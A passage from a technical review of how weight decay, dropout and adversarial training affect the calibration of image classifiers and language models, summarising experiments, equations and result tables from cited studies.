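Weight decay had become less popular by 2017. The best networks of 2015 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones, partly because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary. Guo and colleagues suspected that using less of it had harmed calibration, so they trained the 110-layer ResNet with a range of decay strengths. The only other regularisation came from batch normalisation and training on altered copies of the images.

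The network made the fewest errors at an intermediate strength of weight decay. ECE kept falling as decay increased well beyond that point, then rose slightly at the strongest settings, perhaps because so much decay interfered with training. Guo and colleagues give these results as curves without numbers, so the exact improvement isn't available.

A developer who chooses the decay strength for accuracy, as most do, would therefore have used too little for the best calibration. Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality". That caution seems excessive for this network, since they changed the decay themselves and calibration changed as a result. It is justified for the broader claim that networks became overconfident because developers stopped using weight decay, since depth, width and the use of batch normalisation changed over the same period.

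### Why scores keep growing

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises confidence from 88% to 98%. If the answer is right, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, so training can keep increasing the scores after the network has learned its training examples.

The network gets some new examples wrong, and the loss on a wrong answer rises from 2.127 at a gap of 2 to 4.018 at a gap of 4. Suppose a network has a gap of 2 on every new example and gets 80% right. Its average loss is 0.527. If further training raises its accuracy to 82% but widens every gap to 4, its average loss rises to 0.738, because its probabilities are worse even though it makes fewer mistakes.

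Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was becoming more accurate in a way that made its probabilities less reliable.

Weight decay limits this growth. Take a tiny network with two layers of one weight each, in which the score gap is the product $w_1w_2$ and every training example is classified correctly. With the penalty from weight decay, the total loss is

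$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-w_1w_2}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(w_1^2+w_2^2\bigr).$$

For any given product, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, and it is then $\lambda g$, where $g = w_1w_2$. The loss stops falling when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}} = \lambda.$$

The left side is the probability of the wrong class, so the network's confidence settles at $1-\lambda$. A decay strength of 0.05 gives a confidence of 95%, and a strength of 0.2 gives 80%. At 0.5 or above, both weights shrink to zero and the network can only guess. The strengths that matter in real networks are far smaller, but the example shows a general weakness of weight decay, which is that it sets confidence without regard to accuracy on new examples. The network is calibrated only if someone happens to pick a strength that makes the two match.

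Other evidence links large weights to overconfidence. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that networks with larger weights tended to be worse calibrated. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) found that last-layer weights grew much larger with the usual loss than with an alternative.

Besides making scores smaller, weight decay can raise the effective learning rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that it works this way in some networks. This can happen when batch normalisation rescales a layer's output, because halving the layer's weights then leaves the normalised output unchanged but doubles the gradient. With plain gradient descent, each training step then changes the weights four times as much relative to their size. Guo and colleagues' ResNet used batch normalisation, so smaller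 scores may not be the only reason its calibration improved.

### When stronger decay fails

Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, suspected that the usual decay rate for ResNets, 0.0001, was too low to have much effect. Raising it to as much as 0.001 improved both the loss on test images and ECE. Above that, further improvements came with lower accuracy. At 0.003 and above, all the weights collapsed to zero, as in the tiny network. At 0.003, this took about 50 passes through the data.

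Joo and Chung also used temperature scaling on the network trained at the usual decay rate to work out how large the scores should have been. None of the rates they tried produced scores close to that size. At 0.001 and below, the scores remained much too large, and at 0.003 and above, they were zero. Joo and Chung suggest that setting a separate rate for each weight might avoid this collapse, but that would need its own rule for choosing the rates.

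They therefore tried penalising large scores directly instead of the weights that produce them, which makes sense if overconfidence comes from scores that are too large. On CIFAR-100, four versions of this penalty reduced the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 13.95% to between 4.67% and 7.77%, and raised its accuracy from 74.6% to about 76%.

### Regularised networks after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling did even better in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% and took a fraction of a second to fit. They also tried a correction with a separate factor for each category, but the factors came out nearly identical, which means the network's scores were mostly too large by a common factor.

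Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that regularising a network during training and rescaling its scores afterwards often gives worse calibration than temperature scaling alone. They compared the ordinary loss with three methods that discourage high confidence: label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than 100% for the correct label; a penalty on large scores; and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. They did not vary weight decay. The table gives the ECE of a 32-layer ResNet before and after temperature scaling.

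| Training method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 6.43% | 0.95% | 19.53% | 1.35% |
| Label smoothing | 2.72% | 2.54% | 2.27% | 1.37% |
| Penalty on scores | 2.93% | 2.71% | 8.07% | 3.92% |
| Focal loss | 3.00% | 1.39% | 2.34% | 2.14% |

The ordinary network was the worst calibrated before scaling and the best afterwards, although label smoothing nearly matched it on CIFAR-100. An exception was a set of news articles, where the penalty on scores gave a slightly lower ECE after scaling than the ordinary loss (2.71% compared with 3.11%). The team chose each method's strength to minimise ECE before scaling, so a weaker setting might have done better after scaling.

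A regularised network can be harder to correct. Suppose there are two possible labels, and half the images are easy and half are hard. Two networks are right on 95% of the easy images and 65% of the hard ones. The first network's scores for the two labels differ by 11.8 on easy images and 2.5 on hard ones, which gives confidences of almost 100% and 92%, and an ECE of about 16%. Dividing its scores by 4 gives confidences of 95% and 65%, which match its accuracy.

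The second network was regularised. Its confidence is 84% on the easy images and 76% on the hard ones, so its average confidence equals its average accuracy of 80%. Its ECE is only 11%, but it is underconfident on the easy images and overconfident on the hard ones. Raising the temperature would worsen the underconfidence and lowering it would worsen the overconfidence, so no temperature brings the ECE below about 11%.

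Wang, Feng and Zhang found signs of this in their networks. They recorded when each network learned each training image, meaning the point after which it always classified the image correctly. In the ordinary network, the largest scores covered a wide range and differed between images learned early and those learned late. With regularisation, the scores covered a much narrower range and the two groups overlapped, most of all with label smoothing and the penalty on scores.

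Histogram binning can correct confidence in opposite directions for easy and hard images, provided that their original confidences differ. After binning, the penalty on scores gave an ECE of 1.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.74% for the ordinary loss. This difference was much smaller than after temperature scaling. Part of the damage therefore seems to be in the spacing of the scores, which binning can correct but a single temperature can't.

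The team also reversed focal loss, so that training gave more weight to examples the network already classified confidently. As expected, this mostly made overconfidence worse. But after temperature scaling, these networks were better calibrated than ordinary ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a very overconfident network's scores can still be useful for estimating its accuracy.

### The same test with weight decay

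Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a range of weight decay strengths. Before temperature scaling, ECE fell as decay increased and then rose again, so too much decay harmed calibration. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost always lower than before, but it kept rising as decay increased. The best-calibrated networks combined weak decay with temperature scaling.

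They also compared two common decay strengths on two networks and four image collections. This table gives the results for one of the networks after temperature scaling, with the weaker decay (0.0001) first and the stronger (0.0005) second. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Images | Accuracy | ECE | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.5% → 95.0% | 0.44% → 0.77% | 0.166 → 0.182 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 95.1% | 0.83% → 1.03% | 0.181 → 0.169 |
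| CIFAR-100 | 73.8% → 77.3% | 2.61% → 4.60% | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 54.1% → 53.1% | 1.43% → 1.66% | 1.99 → 2.06 |

Stronger decay raised ECE in all four cases, and also in the second network. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it lowered the test loss, which measures the probabilities given to the correct labels and so reflects accuracy as well as calibration. On CIFAR-100, many users would prefer the network with stronger decay because it made 3.5 fewer errors per 100 images, even though its confidence was off by two more percentage points.

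To find where the harm arises, Wang and Zhang took trained networks and fitted a simple classifier to the signals from each layer. Calibration after temperature scaling improved through the lower layers, then worsened sharply near the top. In the 18-layer ResNet, moving from layer 15 to layer 17 added only 0.14 percentage points of accuracy on average but raised ECE considerably.

The researchers think the top layers throw away too much information about the image. To test this, they trained separate networks to reconstruct the images from each layer's signals. Images were much harder to reconstruct from the top layers, especially with strong weight decay, and the networks whose signals gave worse reconstructions also tended to have a higher ECE after temperature scaling. A network that keeps only what it needs to name the category may lose the details that show whether an image is a clear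 example or a doubtful one.

This is only a correlation, but they also tested a remedy, which was to stop training the top layers early and then freeze the lower ones step by step. On CIFAR-100, with the stronger decay, this reduced ECE after temperature scaling from 4.60% to 0.93%, while accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.5%. The top layers seem to be involved, although freezing them also gives them less training overall. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) describes a related method that trains the whole network first and then retrains only some of the final layers.

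Strong regularisation may not always make a network's confidence harder to correct after training. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) studied a simple theoretical model with two regularisation strengths, one chosen for the lowest loss and the other for the lowest error. After temperature scaling, the two gave very similar calibration.

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that corrections made after training can also get worse under distribution shift. Weight decay might be more useful in that case, because it doesn't rely on a separate set of labelled examples. Wang and Zhang left distribution shift to future work, so their results don't show whether stronger decay helps with blurred or noisy images.

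### Weight decay in language-model pretraining

Weight decay has a different role in pretraining a language model, where there is usually little overfitting to prevent. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) cite D'Angelo and colleagues, among others, to argue that it mainly stabilizes training and helps it converge.

Weight decay also controls how long a training step continues to affect the weights. Each later step multiplies its contribution by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so after $t$ steps the share that remains is

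$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual decay of 0.1, an update's contribution to the weights falls to 37% of its original size after about 33,000 steps. With a decay of 1.0, this takes about 3,300 steps. The model relearns a pattern that recurs throughout the text before it fades, but a pattern that appears only once may fade.

The best strength of weight decay depends on how developers train the model. Han and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that recommend different strengths. Bergsma and colleagues found that weaker decay gave a lower loss when a model trained on a very large amount of text for its size. Kim and colleagues found that stronger decay gave a lower loss when a model trained on the same text several times, as we would expect if decay limits overfitting.

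Han and colleagues pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights at different weight decay strengths and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. With 20 tokens of text per weight, the best strength for predicting new text was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. The best strength for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was 1.0 for all four models. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on seven times as much text, the best strength was 0.1 for predicting new text and 0.3 for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

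So stronger decay can make a base model worse at predicting text but easier to improve through fine-tuning. This complicates the argument that pretraining produces calibrated models, which relies on the loss being close to its minimum. A higher loss doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, though, because its predictions may be less informative but still calibrated. The tests after fine-tuning measured correctness, solution quality and harmfulness, not calibration.

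### Strong decay in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a small set of questions is more like training an image network, because the model is trained on the same examples many times. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13b, which has 13 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, the model was well calibrated but often wrong. Afterwards it was more accurate, but overconfident in its wrong answers.

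They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights $W^*$ fixed and trains a small correction made from two narrow matrices:

$$W = W^* + \alpha BA.$$

The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The default weight decay of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence because the learning rate was only 0.00005. Each step shrank the weights by only 0.0000005 of their value, which adds up to less than 0.3% over the roughly 5,500 steps of training on the largest set of questions.

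The team therefore tried strengths from 100 to 1,000 on $B$ alone. At 100, each step shrinks $B$ by 0.5%, so it would halve in about 140 steps if nothing else changed it. Strong decay usually improved calibration but tended to lower accuracy. On the smallest sets, which had about 400 training questions, it also stopped the loss on new questions from growing very large. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models did not prevent this without strong decay, but combining the two gave the lowest loss.

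The effect depended on which matrix was decayed. Decay on $A$ alone left the loss high, and decay on both matrices greatly reduced accuracy. As $B$ approaches zero, the model returns to its original weights, with which it was already well calibrated. In an image network trained from scratch, weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero, which would erase what the network has learned. The improvement in LLaMA is therefore weak evidence that smaller weights make models better calibrated in general.

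Strong decay may not always reduce accuracy in fine-tuning. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' MNLI comparison, described earlier, weight decay roughly halved ECE and left accuracy almost unchanged. But the LLaMA experiments did not include temperature scaling as a baseline, so they can't show whether strong decay is better than rescaling the scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Would weight decay reduce false statements?

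None of these experiments counted false statements in text that a model wrote freely. Every LLaMA question had a correct option, and the model could not abstain. A program could have withheld low-confidence answers, but the temperature-scaling results suggest there may be better ways to produce the confidences it would need.

Strong weight decay in pretraining could even increase hallucination. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bordt and colleagues, which found that weight decay makes models forget more of the benchmark questions accidentally included in their training text. Models might also forget facts that appear only once. A model that had forgotten someone's birthday would have to guess or abstain, and weight decay doesn't train it to abstain. Researchers could test this by training models with several decay strengths on artificial biographies, then asking about people mentioned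 once, often or never, and allowing "I don't know" as an answer.

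## Dropout: corrupted images, noisy text and language models

Dropout switches off random units while a network trains. Most of the evidence that dropout improves calibration comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which also switches off units when the network makes predictions. On corrupted photographs, it gave much lower calibration error than a plain network, although averaging several separately trained networks usually did better. Later tests on language models had mixed results. Using dropout in pretraining makes language models worse at predicting text, and the main study of this effect did not measure calibration or hallucination.

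### From one pass to many

Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities from several random passes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and in three passes their scores differ by 8, 4 and 0. The three confidences are 99.97%, 98.2% and 50%, which average 83%. A single pass with all units on would give a gap of about 4 and a confidence of 98%. For another input whose gap is close to 4 in all three passes, averaging would leave the confidence at about 98%. Monte Carlo dropout therefore lowers confidence where the passes disagree, whereas temperature scaling would give both inputs about the same confidence. Averaging can also change which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy may rise or fall.

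The procedure needs no change to training if the network already used dropout. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) presented this as the main attraction, since networks trained with dropout were common and their developers were discarding the extra information.

### The Bayesian interpretation

Training normally produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian would consider all of them and average their predictions in proportion to how plausible the data make them:

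$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace $p(w \mid \text{data})$ with a simpler distribution $q(w)$. To draw from it, take the trained weights and set random columns of them to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed into those columns. The best $q$ of this kind minimises

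$$-\int q(w) \log p(\text{data} \mid w)\, dw \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

where $p(w)$ describes which weights seemed plausible before training and KL measures how far $q$ is from it. The first term is the usual loss averaged over random draws of the weights, and dropout training already estimates it by using one random draw per example. The second term works out as approximately a penalty on large weights. So anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted $q$, and averaging $T$ random passes approximates the Bayesian prediction:

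$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t), \qquad w_t \sim q.$$

One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The networks had to extend the curve far beyond the years in their training data. All of them predicted an absurd value for a distant date, but only the network with ordinary dropout, which used a single pass, gave no indication of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the predictions for that date varied widely from pass to pass.

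A common objection is that dropout noise is a poor substitute for real uncertainty about the weights. Take a unit that contributes $c$ to a score on average. At dropout rate $r$, its contribution is 0 with probability $r$ and $c/(1-r)$ otherwise, so it has a standard deviation of

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{r}{1-r}}.$$

At $r = 0.1$ this is a third of $c$, whether the network learned from a hundred examples or a million. Uncertainty from limited data should shrink as the data grow, typically to a tenth with a hundred times as many examples. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the number of examples appears in the formula for weight decay but not in the dropout rate, which the programmer chooses.

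The objection isn't decisive, because a network can spread the same contribution over $k$ units, which cuts the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Training encourages this because erratic outputs raise the loss. A programmer can also tune the dropout rate on held-out examples. But one rate for the whole network can't reflect that the data determine some weights far better than others. And even if dropout approximates a Bayesian model, we can only find out how closely by experiment.

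A badly chosen dropout rate can make a network underconfident. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a network to separate two rings of points. With standard Monte Carlo dropout, its accuracy was 96.5% and its ECE was 7.2%. More than half of that calibration error was underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100% and overconfidence can therefore account for at most 3.5 points. Searching automatically for a better dropout rate and other settings, with a changed loss, reduced ECE to between 3.4% and 3.7%.

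### Corrupted photographs

The main test of Monte Carlo dropout on noisy inputs came from Google. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-layer ResNet on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on clean photographs from ImageNet. They then tested each network on corrupted versions of its test set, using 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity each.

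They compared a plain network with four alternatives. Temperature scaling used a temperature fitted to clean images. Monte Carlo dropout averaged 128 random passes, with dropout before every layer except the input. Last-layer dropout, which needs less computation, dropped only the signals that feed the final layer. An ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

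The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted versions, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
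| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling works well on clean images, but it uses a single temperature, and a value that suits clean images is too low once blur has made the network less accurate. Monte Carlo dropout did better than temperature scaling in all four columns. At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, however, the difference was only 0.6 points, and only the ensemble stayed reasonably well calibrated.

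ECE alone makes dropout look better than it was on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues also report the Brier score, which for one image is

$$\sum_{k} (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A network that gives 80% to the right label and 20% to one other scores 0.08. If those two probabilities were the other way round, it would score 1.28. Lower is better, and the score rewards accuracy and informative probabilities as well as calibration.

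On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout improved the median Brier score from 0.425 to 0.349, and the ensemble reached 0.299. On ImageNet, dropout worsened it from 0.733 to 0.754, while temperature scaling gave 0.726 and the ensemble 0.667. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout was consistently better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but its Brier score on ImageNet was worse than that of temperature scaling. If dropout improved calibration there but still worsened the Brier score, its probabilities probably distinguished the correct label from the others less well. The team tuned the dropout rate on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, so a poorly chosen rate may be the cause.

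To check whether the ensemble did better simply because ten networks have more weights than one, the team doubled the width of the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium or severe corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first five members, and Monte Carlo dropout also gained little after about five passes. With five members or passes, the two methods need similar computation at test time, but the ensemble requires training and storing five networks.

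In the same benchmark, a more faithful Bayesian method was not always better calibrated than dropout, despite the objection that dropout noise is too crude. This method, stochastic variational inference, learns how uncertain each weight is instead of applying a fixed rate of noise. It coped best with rotated and shifted handwritten digits, where it clearly beat dropout. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, its median ECE was 6.4%, nearly twice that of Monte Carlo dropout, and the team couldn't get it to work well on ImageNet.

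### Unfamiliar topics and scrambled data

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network on posts from ten internet newsgroups, then tested it on posts from ten others and on sentences from a completely different collection. They did not add spelling mistakes or remove words, so the experiment tested unfamiliar topics, not noisy text. The network could choose only among its ten training topics, so every answer about an unfamiliar post was wrong. The researchers therefore looked at whether its confidence fell low enough for a threshold to exclude those answers.

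The ensemble did best. Monte Carlo dropout, with a dropout rate of 0.1 and five passes, separated familiar posts from unfamiliar ones more clearly than the plain network did. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar newsgroups. Last-layer dropout was worse than the plain network and gave more wrong answers with high confidence. The results appear as charts, without exact error rates to compare.

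Another of their experiments, on records of online advertisements, was closer to noisy text. Each record had 13 numbers and 26 categories, and the network predicted whether someone would click on the advertisement. To simulate noise, the team replaced varying proportions of the categories with random ones. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest median ECE, 8.5%, compared with 9.7% for the plain network and 10.0% for the ensemble. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with an ECE of 11.3%. The ensemble had a better Brier score than dropout under mild noise, but dropout did better when more than about 60% of the categories were random.

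On DNA sequences from bacteria, the methods ranked in much the same order as on photographs, with dropout ahead of temperature scaling and behind the ensemble, but none was good enough to rely on. When the test mixed the ten types of bacteria from training with 60 unfamiliar types, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

In all these results, the dropout networks differed from the plain ones both in how they trained and in how they answered, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with a single pass. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' MNLI comparison, described earlier, dropout lowered ECE, but weight decay lowered it further.

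### Adding dropout to trained language models

Later studies applied Monte Carlo dropout to already trained language models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. Its task was to decide whether two database records, such as two shop listings, describe the same thing. Each figure here is the average ECE over five runs.

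| Records | No correction | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.93% | 1.47% | 1.93% |
| Citations, tidy | 0.41% | 0.36% | 0.38% |
| Citations, jumbled | 0.43% | 0.38% | 0.42% |
| Songs, tidy | 3.91% | 3.52% | 3.81% |
| Songs, jumbled | 4.10% | 3.77% | 3.81% |
| Companies | 5.52% | 4.24% | 5.43% |

Dropout changed little, and almost none of its improvements were statistically significant. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than dropout on all six sets, and its improvement was significant on four. In the jumbled sets, half of the entries were in the wrong field, but the models had trained on similarly jumbled records, so this was not a distribution shift.

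The team applied dropout only to a layer they had added on top of RoBERTa. They note that all ten passes therefore started from the same internal signals and gave very similar predictions. This setup resembles the last-layer dropout that did badly in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, so the experiment is weak evidence against applying dropout throughout a model.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, did apply it more widely, to five open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model first solved a mathematics problem in the normal way, with dropout off. The program then kept the written solution fixed, switched dropout on, and recomputed the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer several times. For each token, it measured disagreement between the passes as

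$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution over tokens in pass $t$, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy. Confidence was 1 minus the disagreement, with negative values set to 0, averaged over the answer's tokens.

Suppose the answer has one token and the model makes two passes. If the first pass gives 99% to "7" and 1% to "8", and the second does the reverse, the disagreement is 0.64 and confidence is 36%. But if both passes give each digit 50%, the disagreement is 0 and confidence is 100%, although the model is guessing. This flaw may matter little in practice, because Ma and colleagues found that individual passes usually favoured one token strongly.

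Across the five models and three sets of problems, dropout gave the lowest ECE in six of the 15 combinations, including all five on GSMHard, the hardest set. Llama-3.1-8B got only 35% of the GSMHard problems right. Its average probability for the answer tokens had an ECE of 62.2%, compared with 15.2% for the dropout measure. In eight of the other nine combinations, the best measure was the average probability of all the tokens in the solution, which takes no extra passes.

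The dropout measure depended heavily on the dropout rate. On GSM8K, an easier set, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 15.9% at a rate of 0.10, 51.0% at 0.15 and 57.6% at 0.20. The model gets about 82% of these problems right, so most of the error at the two higher rates must be underconfidence. On GSMHard, where low confidence was appropriate, the rate of 0.20 worked best. Four of the five models needed a higher rate on GSMHard than on the easier sets. The rate therefore works rather like a temperature that has to be adjusted until overall confidence matches accuracy on a particular kind of question.

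Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled problems to choose each dropout rate, and about five passes were enough for a stable result. Labelled problems can also be used to correct confidence directly with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to accuracy that never slopes downwards. Applied to the answer-token probabilities from the original solution, it gave a lower ECE than dropout in 14 of the 15 combinations, such as 6.4% instead of 15.2% on GSMHard with Llama-3.1-8B. These fits used hundreds or thousands of labelled problems, but the paper reports that 50 were often enough. A developer with labelled problems of the right kind seems to have little reason to prefer dropout. A curve fitted to one set of problems sometimes made calibration much worse on another, but the dropout rate also had to be chosen again for each set.

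The Bayesian argument also assumes that the network was trained with dropout, and many recent language models apparently weren't. Turning dropout on after training still shows how sensitive an answer is to switching off random units, but there is no reason to think that the random passes represent weights that the training data make plausible.

### Detecting hallucinations

Monte Carlo dropout can help detect hallucinations after a language model has written them. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa, another small classification model, to take a source text, a prompt and a response and predict whether the source supports the response. The examples came from HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT was instructed to write the false responses.

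With one pass, the detector judged 91.3% of 4,500 test responses correctly. Averaging 20 passes with dropout raised this to 93.2%, or about 85 fewer mistakes. But AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranked hallucinated responses above faithful ones, rose only from 0.977 to 0.978. The averaging mostly moved borderline cases to the correct side of the cut-off, and choosing a better cut-off for the single pass might have had much the same effect.

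In the same study, Chundru and Biswas reduced a language model's hallucinations with direct preference optimisation, not dropout. They trained a small Qwen model on pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers, and the share of its responses that the detector flagged fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. The detector had been trained on the same collection of pairs, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this detector doesn't flag.

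A detector reduces the false statements that users see only if the software withholds flagged responses. The detector must also work on the material being checked, and this one did not transfer well to claims from biomedical papers. It flagged nearly all of them as hallucinated and had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. A chatbot that relied on it would have withheld most of the true claims too.

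### Pretraining with and without dropout

Developers of language models have gradually abandoned dropout. The researchers who introduced it in 2012 switched off half of the units, a rate of 0.5. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1, and LLaMA's developers reported no dropout. Dropout prevents overfitting, but a model overfits little when it is trained on each text only once.

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether this was the right decision. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and also tried "early dropout", which switches dropout off after the first 35% of training.

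The models without dropout predicted new text better. The Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage after fine-tuning. On MNLI, the gain was marginal. Early dropout was worse than none. In a further test on the larger Pythia, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly than without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on during all fine-tuning, which made two or three passes through the data, so their advice to omit it applies only to single-pass pretraining.

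They did not measure calibration, and worse predictions aren't necessarily worse calibrated. The advertising networks in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark also went through their data only once, yet Monte Carlo dropout gave them the lowest ECE. A language model pretrained with dropout might likewise be less informative but better calibrated.

They did not measure hallucination either, but they discuss how dropout might affect it. Dropout trains a network not to rely on any particular unit, which might make its answers more consistent when a user rephrases a question, and so less prone to hallucination. They cite a 2018 study of machine translation by Agarwal and colleagues in support. But dropout might also lead the network to store several separate copies of a fact, which could then contradict each other.

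Their evidence on this point is indirect because it doesn't measure how often the models would state something false. They tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, for instance by replacing the correct object of a statement with a different one. With one method, the changes succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. They think this is because those models store each fact in fewer places. With a second method, they found no difference.

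Slower learning could also increase hallucination, as strong weight decay might, because a model that learns less from each training example may retain fewer of the facts that appear only once.

Liu, Bauer and Manning fine-tuned BERT on the second version of SQuAD, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The correct response to these is to select no text, and a model that selects an answer anyway is making an unsupported claim, much like a hallucination. This test could have provided some direct evidence, but they report scores only for the answerable questions.

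## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training aims to make an image classifier resist deliberate attacks by training it on images altered to cause mistakes. It also lowers the classifier's confidence, even on unaltered photographs, and can make it underconfident. It usually makes the classifier less accurate too. Mild adversarial training improved accuracy and calibration on small photographs with noise or blur, but it made classifiers worse at recognising foggy and low-contrast ones.

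### 71 robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) makes the widest comparison. It pairs each of 71 robust networks, most of them adversarially trained, with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The robust networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack. Most of the networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10, and the rest used CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

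The team tested the networks on clean photographs and on two kinds of attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a network's weights to find the small pixel changes that most raise its loss. Most of the robust networks had trained on attacks of this kind. The other attack, Squares, tries random changes until the network gives a different answer, so it doesn't need the weights.

Ordinary networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Under the PGD attack, they were more confident in their wrong answers. Robust networks were less confident in general, and their confidence hardly changed under the Squares attack. The table shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) in two designs trained on CIFAR-10.

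| Network | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18-layer ResNet, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wide 28-layer ResNet, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide 28-layer ResNet, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under attack, a confidence threshold would be useless or worse with the ordinary networks and would work well with the robust ones. On clean photographs, though, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the ordinary networks. Two changes to the design of robust networks recovered part of this loss. A different way of shrinking the image inside the 18-layer network raised its clean AUROC to 0.89, and activation functions with trainable parameters raised the wide network's to 0.90. Very few networks used each change, so it is unclear how general the benefit is.

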